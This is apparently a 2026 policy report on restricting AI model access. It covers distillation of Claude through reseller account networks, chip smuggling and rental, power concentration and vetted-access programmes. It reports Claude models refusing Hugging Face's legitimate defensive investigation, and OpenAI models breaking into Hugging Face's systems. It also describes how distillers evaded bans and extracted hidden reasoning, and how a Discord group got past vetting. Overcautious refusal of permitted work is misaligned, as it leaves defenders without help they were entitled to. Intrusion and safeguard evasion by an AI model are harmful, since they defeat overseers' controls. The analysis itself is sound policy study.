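Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the companies bought access from resellers. One reseller's network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, another took its place. Each account averaged only about 700 exchanges, which might not look suspicious because a busy programmer could have as many. Anthropic detected the operations from thousands of similar requests sent by many accounts, with shared payment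 methods and coordinated timing.

Anthropic detected MiniMax's distillation operation while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. In some of its requests, DeepSeek asked Claude to write out, step by step, the reasoning that might lie behind a finished answer. This produces training material even if a service hides its model's real reasoning.

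These are one company's accusations against its competitors. Anthropic says it traced each operation with high confidence, using internet addresses, details attached to the requests and, in some cases, reports from other companies. Its post describes this evidence but doesn't include the records, so outsiders cannot check the attribution. The account is detailed and plausible, and an error would embarrass Anthropic, but the account also supports the export controls Anthropic has long wanted.

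Distillation would tempt a competitor because the teaching material is very cheap. If each exchange produced 2,000 tokens of answers, the three operations together collected about 33 billion tokens, which would cost about $500,000 at an assumed price of $15 per million. RAND cites training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now old models. This comparison exaggerates the saving, because the three companies still had to train their own models.

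By the same calculation, DeepSeek's share would be about 300 million tokens, the amount O'Brien and colleagues used to retrain a small model. A few hundred thousand well-chosen answers can improve a model's reasoning, but they are unlikely to account for most of what DeepSeek's models can do.

Anthropic also argues that distilled models are dangerous because they are unlikely to keep the teacher's safeguards. This is probably right, since a student trained on answers about coding has no examples of refusals to learn from. The missing safeguards matter less if the developer publishes the student's weights, because users could remove any refusals themselves.

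### Whether distillation can close the gap

In his July 2026 statement for Anthropic, Amodei claims that distillation can bring Chinese models within a few months of American ones but cannot make them equal or better.

Government testers and independent researchers have mostly measured lags of a few months, which fits the first half of his claim. But the lags would look the same if Chinese companies had caught up through their own research. Some of their progress must be their own, since the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission credits them with advances in model design that they could not have copied from Claude's answers.

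A better test would be whether the lag grows when distillation becomes harder. Anthropic announced stronger defences in February 2026, but the lag in hacking that AISI measured in July was shorter than in 2025. This is only weak evidence against the idea that Chinese companies depend on distillation, since they may have used answers collected before February, found new resellers or turned to other American models.

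A distilled model can be expected to stay behind mostly because of timing. The student's developer can begin only when the teacher is on sale, and then needs time to collect answers, train and test. If this takes two months, the student will be at least two months behind the teacher in whatever it learns that way. It will be further behind the teacher's developer, which may already have a better model that outsiders cannot query. A company can therefore protect a model completely from distillation by not offering it to customers, but it then gives up the income.

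A model trained by distillation (the student) can outperform the model it learned from (the teacher) at some things. Its developer can combine answers from several teachers, keep only the best, and then train it further by trial and error on problems that a program can check. Distillation therefore has no built-in limit that keeps students behind their teachers, though it is reasonable to expect them to stay behind overall while American companies keep improving their models and have more chips.

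### Keeping distillation legal

Most distillation is ordinary engineering. Developers use it to make small, cheap versions of their own large models, as Anthropic acknowledges. In a July 2026 open letter, Microsoft and many other companies warned lawmakers not to confuse distillation with misappropriation, and asked for targeted legal and commercial measures against unlawful extraction. OpenAI and Google, which both sell closed models, also signed. Amodei did not, but he agrees with the letter on this point.

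The dispute is therefore about which conduct a law should ban. A law against training on another model's answers would apply to a university that paid for 10,000 answers and used them to train a model for marking essays. A law against false identities, resale to banned customers and coordinated evasion would cover the conduct Anthropic describes without affecting the university. Such a law would be hard to enforce against companies in China, but resellers often need payment services and cloud accounts in countries where American courts have some influence.

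Companies can do a good deal without a new law. Anthropic now looks for coordinated accounts, shares warning signs with other companies, and applies stricter checks to the educational, security research and start-up accounts that resellers used most. It is also working on ways to make Claude's answers less useful for training other models without making them worse for customers. That may be difficult, because a clear explanation of how to solve a problem helps customers and is also useful training data.

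### Rented and smuggled chips

Chip controls slow a rival's training only if the rival cannot use the chips elsewhere. American rules originally covered who received a chip. Since November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips to a Chinese company's subsidiary anywhere in the world. The Commerce Department confirmed this in May 2026, according to CM Trade Law's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

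Renting chips was a way around this. A Chinese company could send its data and programs over the internet to a data centre in, say, Malaysia, train a model on rented chips there, and download the finished weights. The chips never entered China or changed owner. Chinese firms could do this until recently because the earlier rules did not fully cover it, as *US DOJ sends subpoenas to Nvidia for help in probe*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, explains.

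Smugglers move the chips themselves. Typically a company outside China buys them, claims it will use them, and sends them on to China. The Department of Justice (2026), in a joint statement with the Commerce Department, said that 17 people had been charged in six investigations since the start of the current Trump administration, over alleged smuggling of chips worth billions of dollars.

The same statement concerns Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company under criminal investigation. The Commerce Department began looking into the company in 2024. In May 2025 investigators asked Nvidia for records of its sales to Megaspeed, and in June Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed and officials inspected Megaspeed's premises. The statement announced no charges against the company. According to The Jerusalem Post, Megaspeed had recorded $13.3 billion in contracts for Nvidia hardware covered by the controls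 on China, and prosecutors are treating Nvidia as a witness.

At an assumed $40,000 for each chip and its share of a server, $13.3 billion would buy about 330,000 chips, enough to run some 20,000 copies of Kimi K3 at once. Contracts do not show how much hardware arrived or who used it. But a single buyer can become this large before anyone inspects it, and one enforcement failure on that scale would outweigh many small seizures.

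### The remote access rule of November 2026

On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department filed a rule meant to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced chips that they are not allowed to buy. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect three days later as an interim rule, with public comments open until 19 January 2027. Suppliers now need a licence to provide advanced chips to any data centre in the world if they know that the centre will provide a significant amount of computing to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Officials will decide each application on its merits.

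The law firm Morrison Foerster's guide *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold for "significant" as 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. An Nvidia H200 scores about 15,800, so about 760 of them would reach the threshold. That many could run 47 copies of Kimi K3, or train a model of its size in about two years, assuming 30 trillion training tokens and chips running at 40% of their maximum speed.

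The limit therefore allows ordinary business use and small experiments, but not training a frontier model in one place. Data centres linked to work as one are counted together, but a company could still rent 750 chips in each of twenty unconnected centres. It would have trouble training one large model across them, but it could easily run separate copies of a model on all 15,000 chips, for instance to write and check training material.

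Several other provisions matter:

- The rule applies if a data centre starts serving such customers after it has received the chips, so an honest declaration at the time of sale is not enough.
- Centres that already provide this much computing to them have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence if they want to continue.
- Systems that recommend products or posts, such as those of online shops and social media companies, are exempt.
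- Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the department sees a high risk of smuggling. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter reports the sale.
- The rule formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which the government had never enforced, along with its export category for model weights.

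The Commerce Department has thus tightened its control of chips while removing a category that would have applied to the weights themselves. It also allows more direct chip sales to China than it used to. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), a January rule, ended the presumption that the bureau would refuse licences to sell H200s and weaker chips to China. Exporters must meet strict conditions, including checks on customers and safeguards on remote use, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. The US government at least knows about licensed sales, but it has little power to see how the chips are used once they are in China.

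The new rule depends on data centres finding out who their customers are. A Chinese company can rent through a local firm that hides its ownership, much as the distillers used resellers, so the rule requires suppliers and data centres to look for indirect ownership and control. The department also threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and tighter chip controls. It is too early to know how well any of this works, but it already delays honest customers. A Brazilian university that wants its own advanced chips, for example, now has to wait for an American licence.

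Renting chips leaves more control outside China than smuggling them, because a data centre's owner can cut off a customer but nobody can switch off a smuggled chip from abroad. If enforcement only moves Chinese companies from rented chips to smuggled ones, it will make their work more expensive but also harder to monitor.

### Detecting a failure

| Route | Main measure against it | How a failure would show | Cost to honest users |
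|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of weights | Few copies, slow outgoing connections, vetted staff, outside inspections | Possibly not for years; sometimes a copy appears online | Higher prices; less convenient access for staff and partners |
| Theft of methods | Dividing up knowledge, isolated workplaces | A rival suddenly uses an unpublished technique, though it may have discovered it | Slower research; less freedom to travel, publish and change jobs |
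| Distillation | Identity checks, searches for coordinated accounts, action against resellers | Many similar requests from linked accounts; a rival catches up soon after each release | Loss of privacy, mistaken bans, less visible reasoning |
| Rented chips | Licences for data centres, checks on who owns the customer | A rival trains larger models than its known chips allow | Paperwork and delays for cloud companies and their customers |
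| Smuggled chips | Export licences, inspections, prosecutions | Inspectors cannot find chips that a buyer says it has | Delays for buyers in countries that smugglers use |

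## Weighing what restriction costs

The misuse argument's last premise is that restriction does less harm than it prevents, and the rivalry argument's is that the people who control access deserve more trust than the state they exclude. Opponents of restriction dispute both. Some of the harms they describe are ordinary, such as higher prices. They also warn that a few people might gain lasting control over everyone else, which could be as serious as the dangers restrictions are meant to prevent.

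### Concentration of power

Rose Hadshar's *Extreme power concentration*, published by the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, explains why AI might make it easier for a small group to take power. Large undertakings have always needed many people, and leaders have had to persuade them that the work was at least acceptable. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon needs 1.5 million. A group with enough capable AI could do without most of those workers.

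Hadshar describes three ways this could happen, which may reinforce each other. A group could seize an institution, for example through a military coup with automated weapons. Those weapons might obey one official instead of the law, an attacker might hack them, or a developer might have secretly trained their models to be loyal to a few people. A group could also become so rich that governments depended on it. If AI companies provided most tax revenue, a government would have less reason to look after citizens whose work no longer mattered. Finally, a group that controlled the models people used for news and advice could keep the public from noticing what was happening. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar describes an America that still holds elections while a handful of people decide its foreign policy and investments.

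All this reasoning is about the future, and Hadshar acknowledges high uncertainty. Coups almost never happen in mature democracies, and commercial competition may keep good models available to the public. Her argument is strongest if one developer gets far ahead, which could happen if its models became able to improve themselves. AI companies are trying to build such models. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that self-improvement is the core business plan in the document Anthropic filed before selling shares to the public.

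Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, shares some of the worry. He warns in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI could allow a surprise seizure of power that bypasses democratic oversight. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes his warning that AI companies could use their products to brainwash their users. Fortune (2026) reports that he told an interviewer he was "at least somewhat uncomfortable" with how much power had gathered in a few firms.

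Publishing weights would only partly solve this problem, because running a model also requires chips. A company with a million Nvidia H200s could run 62,500 copies of Kimi K3, while a newspaper that rented sixteen could run one. In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander recalls objecting to OpenAI's early plan to be open because he assumed that anyone with an open model could become a frontier laboratory. He now thinks that people with an open model can use it but not improve on it. This makes open weights less worrying, but also less effective as a check on the companies with the data centres.

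Open weights would help more against control of information. People could consult a model that no powerful group was running, and auditors could search the weights for hidden loyalties. But in Hadshar's hypothetical scenario, the public's weaker models cannot detect the bias in the stronger ones, so published models would have to be close to the frontier to help much.

Access to model weights can also help people who want to seize power. The Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic in February 2026 after a dispute over using Claude for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island*. A company that hosts its model can refuse such uses, even to its own government, but it loses that ability once an army has downloaded the weights or an official has stolen them.

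The danger also depends on how many gatekeepers there are and whom they serve. Several rival companies that sell access to almost anyone concentrate power much less than one organisation that keeps its best model for itself. In Hadshar's scenario, the danger starts when the US government, afraid of China, merges all American AI development into one secret project. Her scenario is therefore more a warning about the rivalry argument than about a rule against publishing weights.

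### To whom gatekeepers answer

Oversight of the gatekeepers is a separate remedy, but Anthropic's October 2026 filing shows that shareholders may provide little of it. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes the main classes of shares.

| Class | Holder | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public and the co-founders | One per share, but never more than 49.9% in total | Yes |
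| F (one share) | A holding company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% on almost everything, including the directors the trust does not choose | None |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of the board | None |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires them | Same as Class A |

According to the filing, buyers of Class A shares "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter". Each co-founder owns about 240 million of these shares and has pledged to give away 80% of their stake. Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund holds 846.8 million shares, about 5% of the company, so the seven co-founders own roughly 10%. After their gifts, they would own about 2% and still have 50.1% of the vote. If most of them cannot agree, their special share follows the public's votes. It disappears once fewer than three of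 the seven have remained in the holding company for 90 days.

This structure has a safety advantage because investors cannot force the company to release a model that its leaders consider dangerous. But it leaves the leaders answerable mainly to the trust. Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and that the trust looks good for governance but not for AI safety. The trust's four current members are the head of a global health organisation, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a physicist, and its fifth seat is empty.

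Suppliers can put pressure on a customer without any votes, but they have no particular reason to do so on the public's behalf. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Google bought about $10 billion of Anthropic's stock in November and Broadcom about $1 billion. Broadcom also supplies the company with computing equipment and offers to help finance it.

A government answers to voters, but it can also use its power over AI companies to reward friends and punish critics. Amodei proposes that the government be able to block a model only after outside tests, and only because of hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, or automated research that would speed up the other three. He also wants safeguards against political favouritism. Companies and government could then check each other to some extent. Hadshar suggests strong internal security and audits for hidden loyalties, so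 that no insider can secretly retrain a model to serve their own interests. The same security would also make theft harder.

None of these remedies requires a company to publish its weights. Publishing weights would not make the remedies unnecessary either, because a company that publishes one model can still keep its next model, and its plans for that model, secret.

### Which research needs the weights

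Outside researchers are another check on developers. Open weights let them examine and stress-test a model directly, as the think tank Centre for Future Generations points out in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* How much they would lose without the weights depends on what they are studying.

| Question | What researchers need |
|---|---|
| What dangerous things can the model do? | Hosted access with the safeguards off |
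| How are people misusing it? | The developer's records, which the weights do not contain |
| How does it reach an answer, and does it hide a goal? | Its internal calculations, through the weights or a service that lets researchers read and alter them |
| Can someone train away its refusals? | The weights, or hosted fine-tuning without filters |
| Does leaving out dangerous training data work? | New models trained for the purpose, with known data |
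| Can others repeat the study in five years? | A fixed copy that the developer cannot withdraw |

AISI and Irregular have done the first kind of work on closed models. O'Brien and colleagues did the fifth kind by training their own small models. Even the weights are not enough to answer some questions. Armilla AI's *The AI Market Will Not Belong to Five Models* notes that the developers of Kimi, DeepSeek, Qwen, GLM and Llama disclose relatively little about how they built their models.

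Deeper hosted access could in principle answer most questions about a model's internal workings, but the developer decides who gets it, can watch what they do, and can end it if it dislikes the results. Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, objects to letting a handful of companies decide who may work at the frontier. He takes the dangers of AI seriously and does not want openness at all costs. He proposes a research commons with enough resources to compete.

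Limited resources may hold researchers back more than lack of permission does. At an assumed $3 per chip-hour, running one copy of Kimi K3 costs about $35,000 a month, which few university groups can afford. Many general findings also do not depend on the newest model. Hossain and colleagues, for example, tested resistance to tampering on small models that are cheap to run. But researchers cannot use older weights to find out whether a new frontier model has a particular fault. A developer that withholds a model should therefore let independent groups examine its internals and publish their findings without the developer's approval.

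### Prices and competition

Closed models usually cost more than open ones. The think tank American Action Forum cites a study that found they cost six times as much on average, and estimated that a shift to open models could cut average prices by more than 70%. It also cites a report that open models had about a third of usage on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, by late 2025. These figures are consistent, since if open models handle a third of all use at a sixth of the price, moving everyone to them would cut the average price by 77%.

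The real saving would be smaller, because some customers pay more for a better model. Even so, the open models in AISI's tests were much cheaper than the closed ones on hacking tasks that both solved equally well.

Open-weight models also limit what closed developers can charge. Alderson, in *Open weights are quietly closing up*, says he would readily pay ten times today's prices, and fears that a few companies would raise prices to capture that difference if they had no open competitors. One customer's view is weak evidence about a whole market, but others who depend on AI may be in a similar position. Anthropic has so far shown little sign of monopoly profits. Mowshowitz gives its adjusted operating margin for the third quarter of 2026 as 11%, on revenue of $16.8 billion. Competition from open models may be one reason the margin is so low.

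Open weights also let more people build products. By August 2025, developers had shared over 38,000 altered versions of Mistral's models and 140,000 of Meta's Llama, according to AI Frontiers. Brookings adds that the developer of a closed model will make only a few programs to direct it, such as Claude Code for programming, whereas anyone can write one for an open model.

Restricting only the most dangerous models would give up a small part of this. Suppose a company spends $60,000 a month on a closed frontier model and could run an equally good open one for $10,000. A six-month delay in publishing the open model would cost the company up to $300,000. It would lose less if an older open model could do most of the work, which is likely. The July letter itself recommends saving frontier models for frontier problems and using smaller, specialised ones everywhere else.

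The design of a rule can harm competition more than the delay does. AI Frontiers argues that liability and licensing rules favour closed developers, who can comply more easily because they keep control of their models. Exemptions for cheap models help newcomers only until they approach the frontier. The law firm Mishcon de Reya also thinks restrictions may favour large AI companies, though it considers Anthropic's concerns about hacking credible. This risk to competition is a good reason to base rules on what a model can do and to pay for testing small developers' models.

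### Privacy and independence

Some customers want to run a model themselves whatever it costs. A hospital that uses a hosted model relies on the developer's promise to protect patients' records, but if it runs the model on its own machines, the developer never receives them. Mishcon de Reya lists sensitive data, regulated work and authorised security testing among the legitimate professional uses of open models. Brookings adds vehicles and rescue drones, which cannot wait for an answer from a distant server or stop when the connection fails.

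Suppliers of hosted models can also withdraw the service or refuse work. In June 2026, Anthropic's newest models went offline for nearly three weeks. In July, after OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face's systems, Hugging Face staff first asked Claude Opus and Fable to help investigate, according to Brookings. The models refused much of the work because their safeguards treated analysing an attack like launching one. The staff then turned to GLM-5.2, which gave them valuable help.

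This is a strong example because the people who were refused were plainly defending themselves in an emergency. An approved account with looser filters would probably have solved the problem if Hugging Face had arranged one beforehand. But it would not have given the company privacy or protected it against a supplier withdrawing its service.

A restriction on new models leaves users with all the open-weight models they already have. Armilla AI, which sells services to companies that use AI, argues that a company can be independent without being able to rebuild a model, as long as it can hold the weights, run, adapt and test the model, and move it to another computing provider. An older model allows all of that, so users give up the combination of independence and the highest capability.

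How much that matters depends on how fast AI improves. An accountant with a year-old model may lose nothing today, but could lose every client if rivals' hosted models became far better. Alexander thinks that if AI becomes central to life, open weights could determine whether people are "free yeomen" or "corporate serfs". He believes the other ways to keep people independent are fewer and harder.

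### Strengthening society instead

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that governments can keep powerful AI from spreading, because any given capability becomes cheaper to build over time. They also think that relying on restriction makes society fragile, since there may be little other protection once it fails. They would put more effort into resilience, meaning society's ability to prevent, absorb and recover from harm whoever has the technology. For example, a model asked to write a persuasive email often has no information about whether it is for marketing or fraud, but an email provider can see who sends it to whom and is better placed to stop the fraud.

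AI Frontiers makes a similar case and lists others who can help. Banks can block suspicious payments, software companies can repair flaws, and sellers of fertiliser or synthetic DNA can control dangerous orders. These defences work whether criminals use closed models, open models or no AI at all.

Narayanan and Kapoor are probably right that most restrictions will eventually fail. Open-weight models have recently matched closed ones within months. But resilience works only if the defences are ready before the restriction fails, and some defences, such as producing and distributing a vaccine or replacing the cryptography that protects the internet, take years. Delay is part of a resilience strategy for dangers that require such slow defences, but it adds little against email fraud, where providers can change their filters within days.

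People may also put off building defences while they feel protected. If Alexander is right that governments rarely prepare for a threat, they may not build defences whether or not the weights are published. Publishing them would then expose an unprepared society, and delaying would give it time it didn't use. Before relying on publication or delay, decision-makers should check whether anyone has funded the defences and when they will be ready.

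### The open letter of July 2026

Most of these objections appear in *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, an open letter dated 24 July 2026. It followed the debut of Kimi K3, which Axios says alarmed Silicon Valley, and reports that some US officials were considering restrictions on Chinese models. PPC Land counts 77 organisations among the first signatories. By 2 August there were 235, according to *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026), and the list later grew to about 270. Willison says Microsoft organised the letter, while Axios credits Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang.

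Microsoft and the other signatories claim that open weights widen access to AI, strengthen competition and give customers control of their data. They also claim that openness improves safety because more people can find faults and develop safeguards, whereas a few closed models would each be a single point of failure. They concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", since developers cannot control weights after release and have difficulty tracing altered versions. They ask the government to help start-ups and researchers get computing power, to invest in shared data and tests, and to avoid "premature restrictions".

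Many signatories would gain commercially from what they recommend.

| Signatories | Examples | Likely interest |
|---|---|---|
| Chip makers | Nvidia, AMD, Intel | More buyers, and less dependence on a few large ones |
| Cloud companies | Amazon, Microsoft, CoreWeave | Customers who rent computers to run open models |
| Publishers and hosts of open models | Mistral, Reflection, Hugging Face, Together AI | Their main business |
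| Companies that use AI | Uber, Spotify, Notion | Lower prices and a choice of suppliers |
| Security companies | CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks | Models that will do defensive work |
| Sellers of closed models | OpenAI, Google | Less obvious, though both also publish some open models |

OpenAI and Google gave up little by signing the letter, since it does not commit anyone to publish a model. Their signatures are therefore weaker evidence that they acted against self-interest than they may seem, even though cheap open models compete with what they sell.

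Anthropic, the only frontier company that Axios found had declined to sign, has an obvious interest on the other side, since it sells closed models and was preparing in July to sell shares to the public. In his reply for Anthropic, Amodei called for mandatory tests of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. Such a rule would be harder on open models, because they would have to be safe even after users had removed their filters, while a closed model could pass because its filters work. The stricter requirement reflects a real difference in danger, but it would also benefit Anthropic.

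Some of Amodei's positions go against his company's interest. He opposed banning American businesses from using Chinese open-weight models, although he recognised that a ban would shield American AI companies from competition. He also signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter in which more than 1,300 AI company employees asked the US government to help develop ways to control the pace of automated AI development. But Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as ruling out a unilateral slowdown, and thinks it plays down how much the company would sacrifice for safety.

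Both sides have commercial interests, so their motives do not settle the matter. The letter's claims about access, competition and customers' control are largely right, and Amodei accepts them, though he says only that open weights strengthen competition for at least some uses. Its claims about safety are weaker. The signatories compare open weights with open-source software, but a programmer can read software, find a fault and send everyone the same repair. Nobody can read a model's weights in that way, and people who hold copies can refuse a repair. The signatories are right that defenders need capable models, but this does not show that defenders gain more than attackers.

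They also do not say what should happen when tests show that a model is dangerous. Amodei's reply, which calls open-weight models without dangerous abilities a public good, also has gaps. Alexander objected in August that the industry expected open-weight models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year, and that the reply left readers to draw their own conclusion about such models. Amodei also wants tests to determine whether open models add to the danger, but the biology trials so far have often been too small or too out of date to settle much.

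### Comparing the costs with the benefits

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, observes that the effects of open models are often hard to measure, so people judge these models by whichever issue they already care about most. It helps to ask how long each drawback of restriction would last and whether a narrower restriction would avoid it.

| Cost | During a delay of some months | Under a permanent or blanket ban | Would vetted access remove it? |
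|---|---|---|---|
| Higher prices | Small, if older open models can do most work | Large, as closed developers face less competition | No |
| Loss of privacy | Only for work that needs the newest model | For more and more work | No; identity checks add to it |
| Dependence on a supplier | Only for work that needs the newest model | For more and more work | No |
| Less outside research | Later study of the newest model | Little study without the developer's consent | Mostly, if researchers can look inside the model and publish freely |
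| Defenders refused help | Serious in an emergency | Serious | Yes, for those approved in time |
| Uses that nobody foresaw | Postponed | Lost | No, since people must state a purpose |
| Concentration of power | Slight, unless AI progress is very fast | Possibly very great | No; the gatekeeper also chooses who benefits |

Restricting a model can cost legitimate users more than it saves by preventing ordinary crime. In the earlier invented example, publishing a model adds two successful attacks a year at £5 million each, so a six-month delay prevents one. If 10,000 businesses would each have saved £100 a month by running the model themselves, the delay costs them £6 million. That is more than the £5 million it saves, so the developer should publish. In the pandemic example, the same delay prevents 200 expected deaths at £30,000 each, far less than governments commonly spend to save a life.

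For a danger on that scale, the only drawback of restriction in the table that could justify publication is concentration of power. At the current pace of progress, delaying publication adds little to that concentration. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google already keep the weights of their best models, so a rule against publishing would increase their lead over the public but not over one another. Open-weight models have recently trailed closed ones by four to seven months at hacking, and a further six-month delay for each model would widen the gap to ten to thirteen months. Most users could accept that, but the gap might be too large if AI began to improve itself quickly. A permanent ban on publishing frontier models would be harder to justify, because the gap could grow every year and the companies that gained from the ban would have more and more money to spend on keeping it.

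## Choosing who gets access, and on what terms

A developer that withholds a model's weights can still let people use the model, but it has to decide who gets access. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each built a system for deciding this, mainly for models that are good at hacking.

### Arrangements between secrecy and publication

| Arrangement | Who checks applicants | What the developer can log | How access ends | How it tends to fail |
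|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defenders first | The developer, which picks partners by hand | Requests and answers | The developer closes the account | Large, well-known organisations get in and small ones do not |
| Staged widening | The developer, sometimes with a government | Requests and answers | Each stage gives way to a wider one | A stage is too short for anyone to repair much |
| Vetted access by sector | The developer, through checks on identity and purpose | Requests and answers, unless the customer has a no-storage agreement | The developer bans the account | False identities, resale, stolen logins |
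| Deeper access for researchers | The developer or a public institute | Requests, and experiments on the model's internals | The agreement runs out | The developer turns away its critics |
| Weights lent under licence | The developer or a review committee | The download, and little after it | The licence ends, but copies may remain | One borrower leaks the file |
| Publication after a delay | Nobody, once the delay is over | Nothing | It cannot end | Nobody uses the delay |

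Developers often combine these arrangements. Anthropic's Project Glasswing, for example, started with selected defenders and then widened in stages.

### Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic gave only about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview. They included Microsoft, Nvidia and Google, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). The independent developer Willison supported the restriction the same day in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026).

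The partners soon found far more flaws than people could fix. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report from late May, says most partners each found hundreds of serious flaws in their own software within a month. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them serious. Mozilla fixed 271 in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Claude model.

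Anthropic also used Mythos Preview to search more than 1,000 open-source projects, many of which depend on volunteers, for security flaws. The model rated 6,202 suspected flaws as serious. Security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, checked 1,752 of these and found that 90.6% were real and 62.4% were serious. By late May Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had fixed 75. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down.

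Few flaws had been fixed, partly because maintainers normally have 90 days before a flaw becomes public. But serious flaws took two weeks to fix on average, and the backlog was growing. By contrast, business customers used Opus 4.7, a weaker model that anyone could buy, to fix more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic says this was because those customers were repairing their own code. An early-access programme therefore does most good when it admits organisations that can repair what they find, or pays for people to do the repairs.

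In June Anthropic admitted about 150 more organisations, in more than 15 countries. It chose them mainly because a successful attack on their software could be catastrophic (Anthropic, *Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). For most partners, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. These criteria are a sensible way to protect as many people as possible with few accounts, but they exclude nearly all small defenders. Anthropic expects hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals to need such tools, and 200 partners are at most 0.1% of that number.

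Anthropic declined to name the new partners, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026), so outsiders could not check how it applied its criterion. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations had by then spent two months lobbying for access. Even an honest selection changes who wins business, because a security company with Mythos can offer customers something that a rival without it cannot.

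After the US government's June order against Anthropic's newest models, the company could at first restore Mythos 5 only to a group of American organisations, leaving out foreign defenders. Some Glasswing partners kept the older Mythos Preview, but Techzine reports that this exception did not help ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, which Anthropic had invited to take part.

The vetting also failed on the first day. A group on the chat service Discord gained access to Mythos Preview on 7 April, before the US government's cybersecurity agency had it, according to Tech Brew (2026). Fortune (2026) reports that one member worked for an Anthropic contractor and that the group used information from an earlier leak to guess where the model was. The group still had access about two weeks later. It reportedly did not use the model for attacks, and Anthropic said it had no evidence of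 any effect on its systems.

Checks on the 50 partners could not have kept the intruders out, because they came in through a supplier. Anthropic could log requests, but this did not end the intruders' access quickly.

In August Anthropic tried a narrower form of access, letting business customers have Mythos 5 search their code through a product called Claude Security. The product returns only the flaws and suggested repairs, refuses requests to carry out an attack, and requires a person to approve each repair, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Expands Mythos 5 Access for AI-Assisted Security Audits*. This lets Anthropic serve many more defenders without trusting each with full access to the model. The product is less useful to professional testers, who need to show that an attack works, and someone with stolen code might still use it to find flaws.

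Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* also announced $35 million in credits for securing open-source software. Testers who need more access can apply to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program. Liu's *Anthropic Trusted Access For Claude Mythos 5.1 & Fable 5.1*, an applicant's account, describes a separate programme for the life sciences. Separate programmes are a good idea because someone Anthropic trusts to test networks doesn't necessarily need help with viruses.

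### OpenAI's vetted access

In February 2026, OpenAI started a pilot called Trusted Access for Cyber, which checks the person making a request as well as the request itself. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) explains that a request to find flaws in code may come from the code's owner or from someone planning a break-in, and both would phrase it the same way. Filters that judge only the request therefore either let attackers through or obstruct defenders.

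In April OpenAI set out to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) promises clear, objective criteria and increasingly automatic checks, because OpenAI does not think it should decide centrally who gets to defend themselves. Automatic checks help small firms, which may have no contacts at an AI company to lobby, but people with convincing false documents can also pass them. Resellers ran some 24,000 fraudulent Claude accounts, which shows how large such fraud can become. Picking partners by hand, as Anthropic did for Glasswing, makes deception harder but favours those the company already knows.

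OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) gives an example of how the company's levels of access differ. The ordinary GPT-5.5 refused to write a program that exploits a published flaw. For a vetted user, GPT-5.5 wrote the program but would not help run it against a live website. A more permissive version, GPT-5.5-Cyber, also prepared that attack and tried it on a practice server. The request included no proof that the user had permission to attack the website, so protection depended on OpenAI's earlier checks and its monitoring.

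By August the system had two tiers, Daybreak Blue for most defenders and Daybreak Red for specialists. Blue removes the filters around the model, while Red gives access to a model trained to refuse less. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often each version completed requests for advanced attack work, such as getting around a login:

| Version | Requests completed |
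|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol with ordinary access | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
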